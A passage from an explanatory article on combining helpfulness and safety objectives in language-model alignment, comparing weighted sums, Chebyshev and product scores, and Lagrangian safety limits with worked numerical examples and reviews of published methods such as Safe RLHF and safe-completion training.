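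The table applies the formula to $A$, $B$ and $C$, with a reference model that gives each response a third of the time.

| $\beta$ | $w$ | Share of $A$ | Share of $B$ | Share of $C$ | Average $(h, s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 18.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | (0.46, 0.72) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 38.4% | 23.3% | 38.4% | (0.59, 0.59) |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 61.2% | 20.4% | 18.4% | (0.72, 0.46) |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | (0.30, 0.90) |
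| 0.01 | 0.5 | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% | (0.60, 0.60) |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | (0.90, 0.30) |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the share of $A$ changes gradually as the weight $w$ rises, but at $\beta = 0.01$ it goes from 0.2% to 99.7% as $w$ rises from 0.45 to 0.55. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives the general result that, with a small penalty, the policy concentrates on whichever responses are best for the chosen weights. The intermediate policies still exist, but a developer would have to set the weight very precisely to get one.

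A large penalty also has a drawback, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model even where that model is poor. Lu, Herman and Yu saw both the benefit and the drawback when they trained a simulated hopping robot with a bonus for randomness. Raising the bonus made training faster and more stable, but the largest of their four settings lowered the final performance.

The penalty can also make a convex front look non-convex, because researchers usually plot the raw scores without it. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.5$, the policy scores 0.588 on each objective, slightly below the midpoint between its neighbours in the table, which is 0.590. With the penalty included, as in training, the policy scores 0.586 and the midpoint is 0.574, so the curve bulges outward. A shallow dent in a plot of raw scores therefore does not prove that the weighted sum has missed anything.

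### Where the proof stops applying

The proofs assume that the policy can assign any probabilities to its responses for each prompt, but a real network has a limited number of parameters and shares them between prompts. The limit is tighter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. A model may therefore be able to represent two policies but not a mixture of them.

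Suppose a response has two halves, and each can be detailed or cautious. A fully detailed response scores (0.9, 0.3) on capability and safety, a fully cautious one scores (0.3, 0.9), and an inconsistent one scores (0.2, 0.2). A capable model can make the first half detailed or cautious with equal probability and match it in the second, which averages (0.6, 0.6). A model too limited to match the halves has to choose each one independently, with the same probability of being detailed. At 50% it averages (0.4, 0.4). This is the most balanced trade-off the limited model can reach, but no weighted sum of the two scores is maximized there. Hu and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in their exact results on small linear networks, and their remedy of choosing at random between two stored models also works here.

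The theorems describe the optimum for each weight, but a real training run takes a limited number of gradient steps from one starting point, so it can also stop before reaching that optimum. If one reward is much easier to earn than the other, where the run ends may depend more on the speed of learning than on the weight.

Some developers run a model deterministically, so that it always gives its most probable response, which removes the mixing on any single prompt. With the reference model used in the table, the most probable response is $C$ for any weight below 0.5 and $A$ for any weight above it, so users never see $B$. But if the reference model instead gives $B$ 60% of the time and the others 20% each, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the most probable response is $B$ for all weights between about 0.40 and 0.60. Over a large set of prompts, switching between types of response from one prompt to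 the next also makes up for much of the lost mixing.

### What experiments have measured

Weighted sums have failed in experiments in small artificial environments. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested Q-learning, an algorithm that normally settles on a single best action in each state. On a non-convex front, the weighted sum found only extreme solutions. The Chebyshev score found several more, and a Pareto version of Q-learning found most of the front. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed Chebyshev score was the most robust choice on highly non-convex fronts in a reinforcement learning benchmark, but neither paper's result concerns language models.

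Other papers say that weighted sums cannot reach concave regions of a front, but report fronts on which this hardly matters. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which trains networks to edit other networks, calls this a "fundamental limitation". But when it trained them to make other networks' predictions less biased, the weighted sum produced a front similar to that of Mahapatra and Rajan's Pareto method, although it needed more weight settings. *Harmony Harness* (2026) makes the same argument about harnesses, the software that lets a language model work as an agent. On one benchmark, its front held two harnesses in the early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives.

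Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They compared their methods with three fixed weightings, which gave accuracy a weight of a half, a third or a quarter. The table shows the runs that used GRPO. Each row is an average over the undominated checkpoints from one set-up.

| Weighting | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
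|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, accuracy at a half | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, accuracy at a third | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, accuracy at a quarter | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted from gradients during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The adjusted weights clearly did better, but a non-convex front cannot be the reason. A model that truly maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal whatever the shape of the front, so no other model can dominate it. Non-convexity would leave gaps between good models, but one adjusted-weight row in the table matches or beats all the fixed weightings on every measure. This suggests that the fixed-weight runs had not reached their maximum. In the paper's analysis, the model learned to be brief quickly and to be accurate more slowly, which supports this explanation. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, because the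 training reward for brevity was pass-or-fail while the table counts tokens.

These runs also had no KL penalty, so the guarantee of a single optimum for each weight did not apply to them. Three weightings are too few to trace a front. The paper's results are good evidence for adjusting weights during training, but they do not establish its claim about the shape of a language model's front. Limited capacity could still produce non-convex regions in such fronts, though none of the experiments above found one.

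### When a balanced average is unsafe

Mixing improves average scores, but an average can be a poor measure of safety. If the prompt is a dangerous request, the half-and-half policy gives the detailed answer $A$ to half the people who ask. Someone who asks ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting it at least once. A policy that always gives the compromise $B$ has lower average scores but never gives $A$. Roijers and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

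Alignment methods often rely on averages because they are easier to optimize. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on the harm in every response, but found it hard to guarantee and limited the average harm instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) starts from a language model that already met such an average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, but training that penalized unsafe responses individually reduced their number.

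Which policy ranks higher can depend on whether the developer averages the scores before or after applying a rule to them. Suppose the rule is to take the lower of the two scores. If the developer averages first, the half-and-half policy gets 0.6 and $B$ gets 0.55. If the developer takes the lower score for each response and then averages, the half-and-half policy gets only 0.3, because $A$ and $C$ each score 0.3 on one objective, while $B$ still gets 0.55. Peng, Tian and Fain study the second approach, known as expected scalarized return, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. Judging a policy by its worst response also favours $B$, since the half-and-half policy can score as low as 0.3 on either objective.

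A developer can keep the weighted sum and change the safety score instead. Suppose a response counts as safe if its original safety score is at least 0.5, and $s$ becomes the share of safe responses. The three responses then score

$$A = (0.9,\ 0), \qquad B = (0.55,\ 1), \qquad C = (0.3,\ 1)$$

$B$ now dominates $C$, and the weighted sum selects $B$ at every weight on helpfulness below 0.74.

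## Which other ways of combining scores reach the missed points?

A developer who wants the compromise $B$ can keep the original scores and change the formula that combines them. In a weighted sum, a high score on one objective makes up for a low score on the other, so $A$ and $C$ beat $B$ even though each scores only 0.3 on one objective. Formulas that limit this effect can select $B$.

### The Chebyshev score

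Let $(h^*, s^*)$ be the ideal point. The Chebyshev score of a model is its largest weighted shortfall from that point,

$$T_w = \max\big\{\,w\,(h^* - h),\; (1-w)\,(s^* - s)\,\big\}$$

and training makes it as small as possible. With an ideal point of (0.9, 0.9) and equal weights, only the largest shortfall matters. It is 0.6 for $A$, 0.35 for $B$ and 0.6 for $C$, so $B$ wins. It also wins at every $w$ between 0.368 and 0.632.

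On the plot of achievable models, picture a rectangle with its top right corner fixed at the ideal point. The weight sets its proportions. The rectangle grows down and to the left until it touches an achievable model, and that is the model the Chebyshev score selects. To reach a particular Pareto-optimal model, the developer chooses the weight that makes the lower left corner land on it:

$$w = \frac{s^* - s}{(h^* - h) + (s^* - s)}$$

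Every other point in the rectangle is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If any of those points were achievable, it would dominate the chosen model, which is impossible. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the front, so a corner can reach points in a notch that a straight line can't.

The Chebyshev score can also tie a response with one that dominates it. Suppose a fourth response $D$ scores (0.55, 0.60). It dominates $B$, but its largest shortfall is also 0.35, so training does not favor it over $B$. $B$ is then only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no response beats it on both scores.

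The developer also needs the ideal point, which is rarely known in reinforcement learning. *GraphAllocBench* uses a moving estimate. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Tchebycheff is another spelling of Chebyshev), rescale each reward using the lowest and highest values seen so far. An error in the estimate acts like a change of weights. For example, if the developer overestimates the best achievable helpfulness by more than 0.25, equal weights select $A$ instead of $B$.

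Training on this score can also be slow, because only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall contributes to the gradient. Each step ignores the other objective, even if it is getting worse, until that objective falls further behind and the gradient abruptly switches to it. Training on this score is therefore a form of alternation that always works on whichever objective is furthest behind. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a plot of training zigzagging toward the solution. Even with convex losses, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best score can take on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth score. Cutting the error to a tenth could then take 100 times as many steps, rather than 10 times as many.

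### Smoothing out the jumps

Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$T_{w,\mu} = \mu \log\Big(e^{\,w(h^*-h)/\mu} + e^{\,(1-w)(s^*-s)/\mu}\Big)$$

When the smoothing parameter $\mu$ is small, the larger shortfall dominates the sum, and the smoothed score exceeds the original Chebyshev score by at most $\mu\log 2$. Both objectives now contribute to every gradient, in proportion to their weights times their exponential terms. For a model that scores like $A$, with equal weights and $\mu = 0.1$, safety gets about 95% of the emphasis and helpfulness 5%. Training resembles a weighted sum whose weights shift toward whichever objective is further behind. When both weights are positive, the best solution is always Pareto-optimal, so smoothing also breaks ties like the one between $B$ and $D$.

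As $\mu$ grows, the smoothing makes the score behave more like an ordinary weighted sum, until it can no longer reach non-convex regions. In the three-response example with equal weights, the score selects $B$ only if $\mu$ is below about 0.44. Lin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every problem has a threshold for $\mu$ below which the smooth score can reach all Pareto-optimal solutions. But a very small $\mu$ makes the gradients abrupt again. Murillo-González and colleagues therefore adjust $\mu$ while training robots, lowering it over time and raising it when the objectives' gradients conflict.

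Lin and colleagues compared the two versions on three multi-task problems, none of which involved language models. The table gives the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Original Chebyshev | Smooth Chebyshev | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (3 tasks on indoor scenes) | −5.67% | +8.54% | +0.88% |
| Office-31 (image classification in 3 domains) | −0.71% | +1.48% | −0.61% |
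| QM9 (11 properties of molecules) | −252.2% | −58.14% | −146.3% |

The original score can in theory reach every Pareto-optimal point, but it did worse than the equally weighted sum on all three datasets, if only slightly on Office-31. Ease of optimization evidently mattered more here than which points a score could reach. The smooth version did better than both on every dataset, but the weighted sum used untuned equal weights, so the table does not show that smoothing beats well-chosen weights.

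There is less evidence for language models. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The model ended at 44% accuracy with the smooth Chebyshev score and about 36% with the weighted sum, but the Chebyshev answers were three to four times as long as those from the paper's own method. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the smooth score only to policies that already meet a safety constraint, and proves that the score can still reach every Pareto-optimal policy among them.

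### Multiplying the scores

A product also penalizes imbalance, and it needs no ideal point. $A$ and $C$ each score $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, while $B$ scores $0.55 \times 0.55 = 0.3025$ and wins. The gradient of the product is

$$\nabla(hs) = s\,\nabla h + h\,\nabla s$$

so each objective's emphasis equals the current score on the other. At $A$, safety gets three times the emphasis of helpfulness.

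Products reach less of the front than the Chebyshev score does. Points with equal products lie on a curve that bends toward the origin, so a product can select a point in a shallow notch but not in a deep one. If $B$ scored (0.5, 0.5), its product would be 0.25, lower than that of $A$ or $C$. A developer could weight the product by raising the two scores to different powers, but $B$ still wouldn't come out highest. The Chebyshev score would still select $B$, with a largest shortfall of 0.4.

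Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero. Doubling every helpfulness score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas it could change the ranking under a weighted sum. But adding 1 to all the scores gives $A$ a product of 2.47 and $B$ only 2.40, so $A$ wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between rewards matter, so a raw reward score has no natural zero. A developer therefore has to put the scores on a fixed scale before multiplying them.

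### Scoring each response or scoring the average

As with the rule of taking the lower score, which policy scores better depends on whether the developer applies these formulas to each response or to a policy's average scores. The table compares a policy that always gives $B$ with one that gives $A$ and $C$ half the time each. Lower is better for the largest shortfall, and higher is better for the product.

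| Policy | Largest shortfall, from averages | Largest shortfall, averaged over responses | Product of averages | Product, averaged over responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $B$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3025 | 0.3025 |
| Half $A$, half $C$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The mixture wins when the developer averages first, and $B$ wins when the developer scores each response. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain in *It's a matter of timescale* that the order makes no difference for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Averaging first suits a company that processes thousands of videos and cares about its total costs, while scoring each outcome suits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

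If the developer averages the scores before combining them, and the model can mix its responses freely, the Chebyshev score reaches no points that weighted sums miss. Qiu and colleagues prefer it because it gives finer control. The best response under a weighted sum switches from $C$ to $A$ at $w = 0.5$, whereas the best mixture under the Chebyshev score gives $A$ with probability $w$.

Scoring each outcome is harder when a task has many steps. Many standard algorithms need to split the score into a part for the present step and a part for the future, and *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that a non-linear score of the total reward does not split this way. RLHF largely avoids this problem because reward models usually score a finished response. The developer can combine the scores then and train on the result like any other reward. With the uniform reference model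 and KL penalty from the earlier example, a product reward gives $B$ 40.9% of responses at $\beta = 0.1$ and 92.8% at $\beta = 0.01$. The equally weighted sum gave it 23.3% and 0.3%.

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can need both kinds of scoring. In their example, an employer assigns workers to tasks that expose them to toxic substances, where one large dose and a slow build-up of small doses do different damage. A chatbot may be similar, since a single dangerous answer can do serious harm, while usefulness is closer to an average over many conversations.

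### Two earlier reward designs

Developers were already combining helpfulness and safety in non-linear ways in 2023. In *Llama 2* (2023), the AI company Meta describes training its chat models with two reward models and a switch between them:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

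Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. It used the safety score as the reward for responses to those prompts and for any other response with a safety score below 0.15. It rewarded the remaining responses for helpfulness alone. It then normalized the reward and subtracted a KL penalty. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If it caught the same share during training, nearly half of the unsafe responses to untagged prompts would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone.

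The switch never selects $B$. On a tagged prompt it selects $C$ because $C$ is the safest response, and on an untagged prompt it selects $A$ because $A$ is the most helpful and its safety score of 0.3 is above the threshold. Helpfulness doesn't count on tagged prompts, so a bare refusal scores the same as an equally safe answer that helps the user.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted responses that were good on both objectives. They call a response good on an objective if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$. Their combined reward adds the logarithms:

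$$u = \log\sigma\big(r_1 - r_1^{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \log\sigma\big(r_2 - r_2^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so $u$ is the log-probability that the response is good on both objectives, if the two judgments are independent given the prompt and response. That assumption may fail, for instance if annotators give lower helpfulness ratings to answers they find alarming.

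Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each objective, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but their chances of beating the reference on both objectives are 81% and about 45%. With $\beta = 1$, training on $u$ makes the first response about 1.8 times as probable relative to the second as it was in the reference model. The new reward $u$ also levels off as the raw rewards rise. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's probability by 10 under the raw reward but by only 1.01 under $u$, which leaves less to gain from exploiting errors in the reward model.

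Wang and colleagues tested this on a small Google language model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. They compared the new reward with weighted sums of the raw rewards, trying nine different weights and reporting the best. The new reward produced more wins however far the policy moved from the starting model. It also produced more wins when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses, so the gain did not come only from easier optimization. The test favoured their method, because a win required a response to be good on both objectives, which is close to what $u$ measures. They trained only on prompts from the helpfulness data, so the result is weaker evidence about openly dangerous requests.

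### OpenAI's safe-completions

In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to decide whether a prompt was acceptable and then comply or refuse. The new method, called safe-completion training, judges the response instead. It first fine-tunes the model on examples of direct answers, partial answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that suggest alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each response to a safety-related prompt earns

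$$r = h \cdot s$$

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response that follows OpenAI's content policy gets $s = 1$, a severe or definite violation gets $s = 0$, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. Since the formula applies to each response, a model cannot make up for a dangerous answer by refusing someone else.

A response can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests through a clear explanation and safe alternatives. The second route matters because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety. A bare refusal with $h = 0$ would earn the same zero reward as a fully dangerous answer with $s = 0$, so training would not favor the refusal. Giving a constructive refusal credit for helpfulness raises its reward above that of the dangerous answer.

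Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness within strict safety limits, but multiplying the helpfulness score $h$ by the safety score $s$ does not enforce a strict limit. For example, a fully compliant answer with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets a reward of 0.60, while a more detailed answer with a minor violation, $h = 0.95$ and $s = 0.7$, gets 0.665. Training therefore favours the answer with the violation.

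OpenAI tested the method against refusal training in the matched pair of models described earlier. An automated grader judged their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, its helpfulness was more than one point higher on the four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though OpenAI suggests that these extra failures were probably less severe. Human reviewers rated 33% fewer of its responses as clearly unsafe.

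The two models differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their rewards. The experiment is therefore evidence that the whole method works better than refusal training, but it does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores or compare multiplying with adding.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with o3, which had learned to refuse. The automated grader rated GPT-5 safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, against 85% for o3. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. GPT-5 was a more capable model with different training data, so safe-completions can explain only part of these gains.

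Failures also became less severe, as they should under a reward that penalizes worse violations more heavily. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

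## Does a safety limit do better than a safety weight?

A weight sets the exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, but the developer finds out how safe the model is only after training. With a limit, the developer chooses the required level of safety $b$ first and asks for the most helpful model that reaches it:

$$\max_\theta \; h(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(\theta) \geq b$$

A limit can select any Pareto-optimal model, whatever the shape of the front. If $b$ equals that model's safety score, no model that meets the limit can be more helpful, because it would dominate the Pareto-optimal one. For example, the limited model described earlier, which chooses each half of its response independently, has its most balanced trade-off at (0.4, 0.4). This trade-off maximizes no weighted sum, but the limit $s \geq 0.4$ selects it.

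Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should state non-negotiable requirements as limits. One of their examples requires at least half of a network's parameters to be zero. Finding a penalty weight that achieved this took seven full training runs, whereas a method that enforces the limit needs one. They also argue that limits make developers more accountable, because anyone can check a model against a stated limit and loosening the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. They accept that weights may suit soft preferences better.

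### The multiplier as a weight that training finds

The standard way to enforce a limit is to add it to the objective with an adjustable multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = h(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(s(\theta) - b\big)$$

Suppose an opponent sees the model and then chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the model violates the limit, the opponent can make $L$ as low as it likes by raising $\lambda$. If the model meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which makes $L$ equal to $h$. Maximizing $L$ against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the original problem.

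Training algorithms reverse the order. They improve the model with $\lambda$ held fixed and then adjust $\lambda$. While $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda b$ is a constant, so the model is maximizing $h + \lambda s$. This is a weighted sum with $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The adjustment is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(b - s)\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the model is not safe enough and falls while it has safety to spare. With more than two objectives, the developer maximizes one and sets a limit on each of the others. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, aligns language models this way, but with a different algorithm, because multiplier methods often oscillate or enforce their limits weakly.

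### A limit that no multiplier can meet

Take the same three responses, $A = (0.9, 0.3)$, $B = (0.55, 0.55)$ and $C = (0.3, 0.9)$, with a limit of $b = 0.5$. $A$ misses the limit, so the best single response is $B$, with $h = 0.55$. A policy that mixes responses can do better. Giving $A$ two thirds of the time and $C$ one third meets the limit exactly and has $h = 0.7$. The Lagrangian of each response is

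$$L(A) = 0.9 - 0.2\lambda, \qquad L(B) = 0.55 + 0.05\lambda, \qquad L(C) = 0.3 + 0.4\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$, $A$ and $C$ tie at 0.7 and $B$ scores 0.6. Training picks $A$ if $\lambda$ is just below 1 and $C$ if $\lambda$ is just above 1, but never picks $B$.

The highest of the three values reaches its minimum of 0.7 at $\lambda = 1$. The best mixture also has $h = 0.7$, so reversing the order doesn't change the result for mixtures. The best single response has $h = 0.55$. The difference of 0.15 is called the duality gap, and it means that no value of the multiplier leads to the best single response.

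The table follows the multiplier with $\alpha = 0.1$, starting from 0.97.

| Step | $\lambda$ | Best response | Safety | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | $A$ | 0.3 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.99 | $A$ | 0.3 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 1.01 | $C$ | 0.9 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.97 | $A$ | 0.3 | +0.02 |

The cycle repeats every three steps, with $A$ appearing twice and $C$ once, so the average over training is $h = 0.7$ and $s = 0.5$, which matches the best mixture. But developers normally deploy the last model, which gives either $A$, which is not safe enough, or $C$, which is less helpful than it needs to be.

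### Damping the oscillation

Real training moves the policy gradually, but the multiplier can still oscillate. Suppose a policy gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The Lagrangian's slope in $p$ is $0.6(1-\lambda)$, and the policy's safety falls short of the limit by $0.6(p - \tfrac{2}{3})$. Small steps on both move $(p, \lambda)$ in a circle around the solution, $(\tfrac{2}{3}, 1)$. The multiplier keeps rising until $p$ falls back to two thirds. By then $\lambda$ is well above 1, so $p$ keeps falling and the policy becomes safer than necessary. If the two updates are simultaneous, the circle slowly widens into a spiral.

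Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw the same delay of a quarter of a cycle in simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They recognized the usual update as integral control, which reacts only to the accumulated error. They added two terms that engineers commonly use in controllers:

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; K_P\,(b-s) + K_I\,I + K_D\,d\}$$

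Here $I$ is the accumulated shortfall in safety, and $d$ is the drop in safety since the last step, or zero if safety rose. The $K_P$ term reacts to the current shortfall, which makes the cycle die out, and the $K_D$ term reacts to falling safety before the model reaches the limit.

For a four-legged robot, the $K_P$ term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. Raising $K_I$ alone also made the robot's safety more stable, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

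Damping can also help where the front is non-convex. Ramirez and colleagues minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \leq \epsilon$. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, but every fixed penalty weight leads to one of the two ends of the range. A multiplier with a large enough $K_P$ term found the solution at every limit they tested. The term makes the penalty grow with the violation, which can hold $x$ at a point that does not maximize any weighted sum. This works because $x$ moves gradually. Damping would not make training settle on $B$ in the table, because training there jumps straight to the best response.

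Later work on simulated control tasks is less encouraging about damping. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between damped and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports that setting $K_P$ or $K_D$ too high itself causes oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates the disturbances acting on the system and compensates for them. The plain and damped updates are both special cases of this controller.

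### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought multipliers to RLHF in 2023. Their cost model learns from comparisons of which response is more harmful and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. The labels set the zero point of the cost, so a positive cost means a response is probably unsafe.

Let $J$ be the amount by which the policy's average cost exceeds the chosen threshold. Dai and colleagues estimate it with a moving average and update the multiplier by

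$$\log\lambda \leftarrow \log\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J$$

The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it makes a small multiplier change slowly. One update changes $\lambda$ by about $\alpha\lambda^2 J$, so a multiplier of 0.1 changes a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected new responses, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew out harmful answers. The cost threshold was 0 in the first round and $-3$ in the other two, so in those later rounds the average response had to be well inside the safe range.

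On the evaluation prompts, many of which were designed to provoke harm, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo ratings, based on human judgments, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

To test whether the multiplier mattered, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but they improved the model less than Safe RLHF did in GPT-4's evaluations.

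This is weak evidence that a limit can reach compromises that a weight cannot. With a KL penalty and a flexible enough policy, each weight has a single optimum, so a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier should lead to the same model as the limit. Safe RLHF's advantage could have come from changing the weight during training, or from the coarse choice of fixed weights. Later papers still build on its method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same alternating updates for models that also take images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

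### Solving for the multiplier first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the oscillation by finding $\lambda$ before they train the model. For any fixed $\lambda$, the KL penalty gives the best policy an exact formula, as it did for weighted sums. Substituting that policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone:

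$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \lambda\,(r_2(x,y) - b)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the helpfulness reward and $r_2$ the safety reward. $D$ is convex, and its slope at $\lambda$ is the amount by which the corresponding policy's safety reward exceeds the limit. The minimum is therefore where the policy just meets the limit, or at $\lambda = 0$ if the policy there already meets it. There is no duality gap as long as some policy exceeds the limit.

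In the three-response example, with a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the minimum is at $\lambda \approx 0.87$. The policy gives $A$ 58% of the time, $B$ 15% and $C$ 27%, and scores (0.68, 0.50).

Computing $D$ requires only scored responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, again from Alpaca-7B. For each of eight safety targets, they solved for $\lambda$ and then trained the model once, using the DPO loss on pairs labelled by the combined reward. Each trained model came close to its predicted safety. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate of $\lambda$. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, however, the estimate was too high for demanding targets, probably because small samples miss the rare responses that are very safe.

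Once $\lambda$ is known, the rest of the training uses it as an ordinary fixed weight. For a model flexible enough to fit the formula, the limit is useful in practice because the developer can choose the weight from a stated target without a series of training runs. If a real network does not fully fit the formula, the second stage does not correct $\lambda$.

### A guarantee for the last model

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, keep adjusting the multiplier during training but correct for the circling. Their optimistic method predicts the next policy and the next multiplier, and uses these predictions in the actual updates. In the version they tested on a language model, the multiplier's latest gradient $g_t$ becomes

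$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

which extends the recent trend by one step. If the shortfall in safety is shrinking, the multiplier stops rising earlier and overshoots less.

They proved that the distance between the current policy and multiplier and the optimal ones shrinks geometrically. The result applies to the last model, whereas standard guarantees for the plain method cover only the average over training. The proof assumes that:

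- some policy exceeds every limit;
- the rewards are bounded;
- the reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability;
- each step finds the exact optimum over all possible policies.

Real networks don't satisfy the last assumption. For them, the theorem guarantees only that training will end near the solution, and this requires further conditions. The distance from the solution depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability, which is tiny for a response hundreds of words long.

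Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-response problem in which the limit allows the more helpful response at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, the plain updates kept oscillating while the optimistic ones converged. But the KL penalty also damps the oscillation somewhat, and a linear approximation near the solution suggests that plain simultaneous updates would converge too if both step sizes were below about 0.24.

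Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic method finished with higher helpfulness and safety scores than the plain one. But they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the plain method unstable. Their learning rate for the policy was about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and their multiplier step was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. They also applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier, so the experiment did not test the full method that the theorem covers. The result is good evidence that the correction tolerates large steps, but a well-tuned run of Safe RLHF might have done just as well.

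### Putting safety strictly first

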